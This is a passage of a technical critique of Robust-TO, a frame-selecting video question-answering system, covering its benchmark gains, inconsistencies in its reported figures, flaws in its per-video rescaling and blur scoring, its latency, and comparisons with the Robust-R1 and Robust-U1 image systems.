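Robust-TO beat Video-R1, the best open baseline, by 5.3 points on clean video and 5.8 points on perturbed video. It clearly answers more questions correctly, but its lead grew by only half a point, or about five of the 1,028 underlying questions, which is too few to show that it copes better with perturbations. Its lead over Qwen2.5-VL grew from 7.6 points on clean video to 8.4 on perturbed video.

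He and colleagues report that Robust-TO leads the best open baseline, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with 45.8%, by 10.6 points in the clean comparison over all eight tasks. This lead also needs a correction, because that version of Robust-TO uses the newer Qwen3-VL. The version built on Qwen2.5-VL scored 50.7%, a lead of 4.9 points.

The perturbations were well suited to a system that selects frames. He and colleagues used ROVA's generator, but applied each effect to only 40% to 60% of the frames in a video. Even at 60%, about 13 of 32 frames stay clean, and Robust-TO keeps at most 12, so a perfect selector could have avoided every perturbed frame if the clean ones held the answer. Selecting frames cannot avoid fog or darkness that lasts for the whole clip. The paper describes its five effects as PVRBench's, but they include no rain, snow or fog, so its scores are not comparable with those on PVRBench.

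### What each part contributes, and at what cost

He and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured accuracy on clean UrbanVideo-Bench questions. Qwen3-VL scored 39.5% when answering directly. Accuracy rose to 42.8% when the model split the question and gathered evidence before answering, then to 49.4% with the tools, 52.6% with the confidence scores and 57.3% with GRPO training. The tools brought the largest gain, and they would be useful whether or not any frame was damaged.

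The evidence that frame selection helps specifically with perturbed video is stronger. With Qwen2.5-VL, selection raised accuracy by 1.6 points on clean video (from 49.1% to 50.7%) and by 3.6 on perturbed video (from 43.5% to 47.1%). Part of the gain on clean video may come from the number of frames, but the same pipeline still scored 2.0 points lower with 21 evenly spaced frames than with selected ones. The exception was route planning, where evenly spaced frames did better with both base models, probably because planning a route requires seeing all of it.

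Some of the other comparisons contain figures that cannot all be right. One replaces the three-part defect score with BRISQUE, an established measure of image quality. Over the five perturbations, Robust-TO averaged 47.8% with BRISQUE and 54.4% with the defect score, both supposedly using Qwen2.5-VL. But the main results give Robust-TO 47.1% with Qwen2.5-VL and 54.3% with Qwen3-VL. If the defect score's results came from Qwen3-VL by mistake, BRISQUE may have done just as well.

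The comparison of ways to average frame reliability has the same problem, because Qwen2.5-VL scores 54.3% on perturbed video and only 50.7% on clean video. In another experiment, removing frame reliability from the confidence scores reduced accuracy from 50.7% to 43.1%. He and colleagues explain that the system could no longer distinguish clean frames from corrupted ones. However, these accuracy figures match those for clean video, which had no artificially corrupted frames.

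Robust-TO is slow, averaging 157.6 seconds and about six tool calls per question. Without frame selection, it took 243.7 seconds. The paper reports an overhead of less than 5% on clean video, but it gives no time for the base model alone, so readers cannot check this. It also doesn't explain how the system can process 20.7 frames on average while keeping at most 12. The 20.7 figure may include the same frame more than once when several tools use it.

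### Where the quality score can go wrong

The rescaling in the first step removes the difference between a good video and a uniformly bad one. For each defect, the software computes

*x*′ = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in that video. Suppose three frames of a clear video have blur scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. After rescaling, they become 0, 0.5 and 1. Three frames in thick fog, with scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, also become 0, 0.5 and 1. The least blurred foggy frame therefore counts as perfectly sharp.

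In steady fog, the system's confidence would fall only if the tools became less confident. That could reproduce the overconfidence that Robust-TO is meant to prevent. However, one case study attributes medium confidence to darkness throughout the clip. Rescaling should have hidden that darkness, so the software may use absolute scores at some stage, although the published formulas do not include any.

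Rescaling can also reject good frames. A frame that is the worst in its video on two of the three measures gets a defect score of at least 0.67 and fails the reliability threshold, even if it is only slightly worse than the other frames.

The occlusion score measures how plain a frame is, not how much of the view is blocked. Suppose 30% of the pixels lie on edges in a drone's view of some buildings, but only 15% do when half the frame is clear sky. The raw occlusion scores are 0.70 and 0.85. If these are the extremes in the video, rescaling turns them into 0 and 1, and the sky frame counts as the most obstructed. A leafy branch in front of the lens has many edges, so it could count as a clear view.

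Noise can make the software rate a frame as sharper than it is. The blur score uses a Laplacian filter, which in its usual form adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. Independent noise in each pixel with a standard deviation of *n* brightness levels adds 16*n*² + 4*n*² = 20*n*² to the variance of the filter's output. At *n* = 5, about 2% of the brightness range, this comes to 500, the value at which the software treats a frame as fully sharp. Even a badly blurred frame with that much noise would therefore get a blur score of zero. Rain streaks and snowflakes could have a similar effect because they also add edges.

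Yet Robust-TO scored 54.0% under noise and 54.1% under motion blur. If its accuracy came mainly from choosing clean frames, noise should have lowered its score more. The tools may have worked well despite this level of noise, or frame selection may matter less than the rest of the system. Counting how many of the selected frames were perturbed would help decide between these explanations.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their list of three defects is short. It leaves out adversarial changes and cases where a sharp but irrelevant object hides the relevant one. They also warn that the model may misjudge relevance in degraded frames.

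Even an accurate quality score cannot help when the only evidence is in a bad frame. If a car runs a red light while a wiper crosses the windscreen, the clean frames before and after may not show the violation. Robust-TO can fetch extra frames when its evidence is weak. It did so three times as often on perturbed video, but only for about one question in four.

### Naming the damage or repairing the picture

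Two systems for still images use the damaged picture instead of avoiding it. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the type and strength of each degradation, describe its effect on the picture, and then reason about the question. This training raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on R-Bench, a test with degraded images, from 0.485 to 0.502 out of 1.

Identifying visual damage does not restore the lost detail. In an example from the team's later work, Robust-R1 described a street scene as dark and compressed but still answered that a car heading left was going straight.

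That later work, *Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has the model generate a restored picture and answer from both the damaged and restored versions. It scored 0.740 overall on R-Bench, compared with 0.577 for its base model, BAGEL. Much of this gain came from image captions, which another language model scored. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by about 6 points.

Restoration can also add false details. Tang and colleagues give the example of an unreadable number plate that comes out sharp but with a made-up number. In their comparison, 4.1% of answers were right with the clean originals but wrong with the restored pictures.

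The method is also slow, taking 55 seconds per question compared with 1.8 seconds for a standard model. Restoration alone takes about 41 seconds per image, so restoring 32 video frames one by one would take about 22 minutes. Video would also require a restored object to look the same from one frame to the next, and Tang and colleagues leave it to future work.
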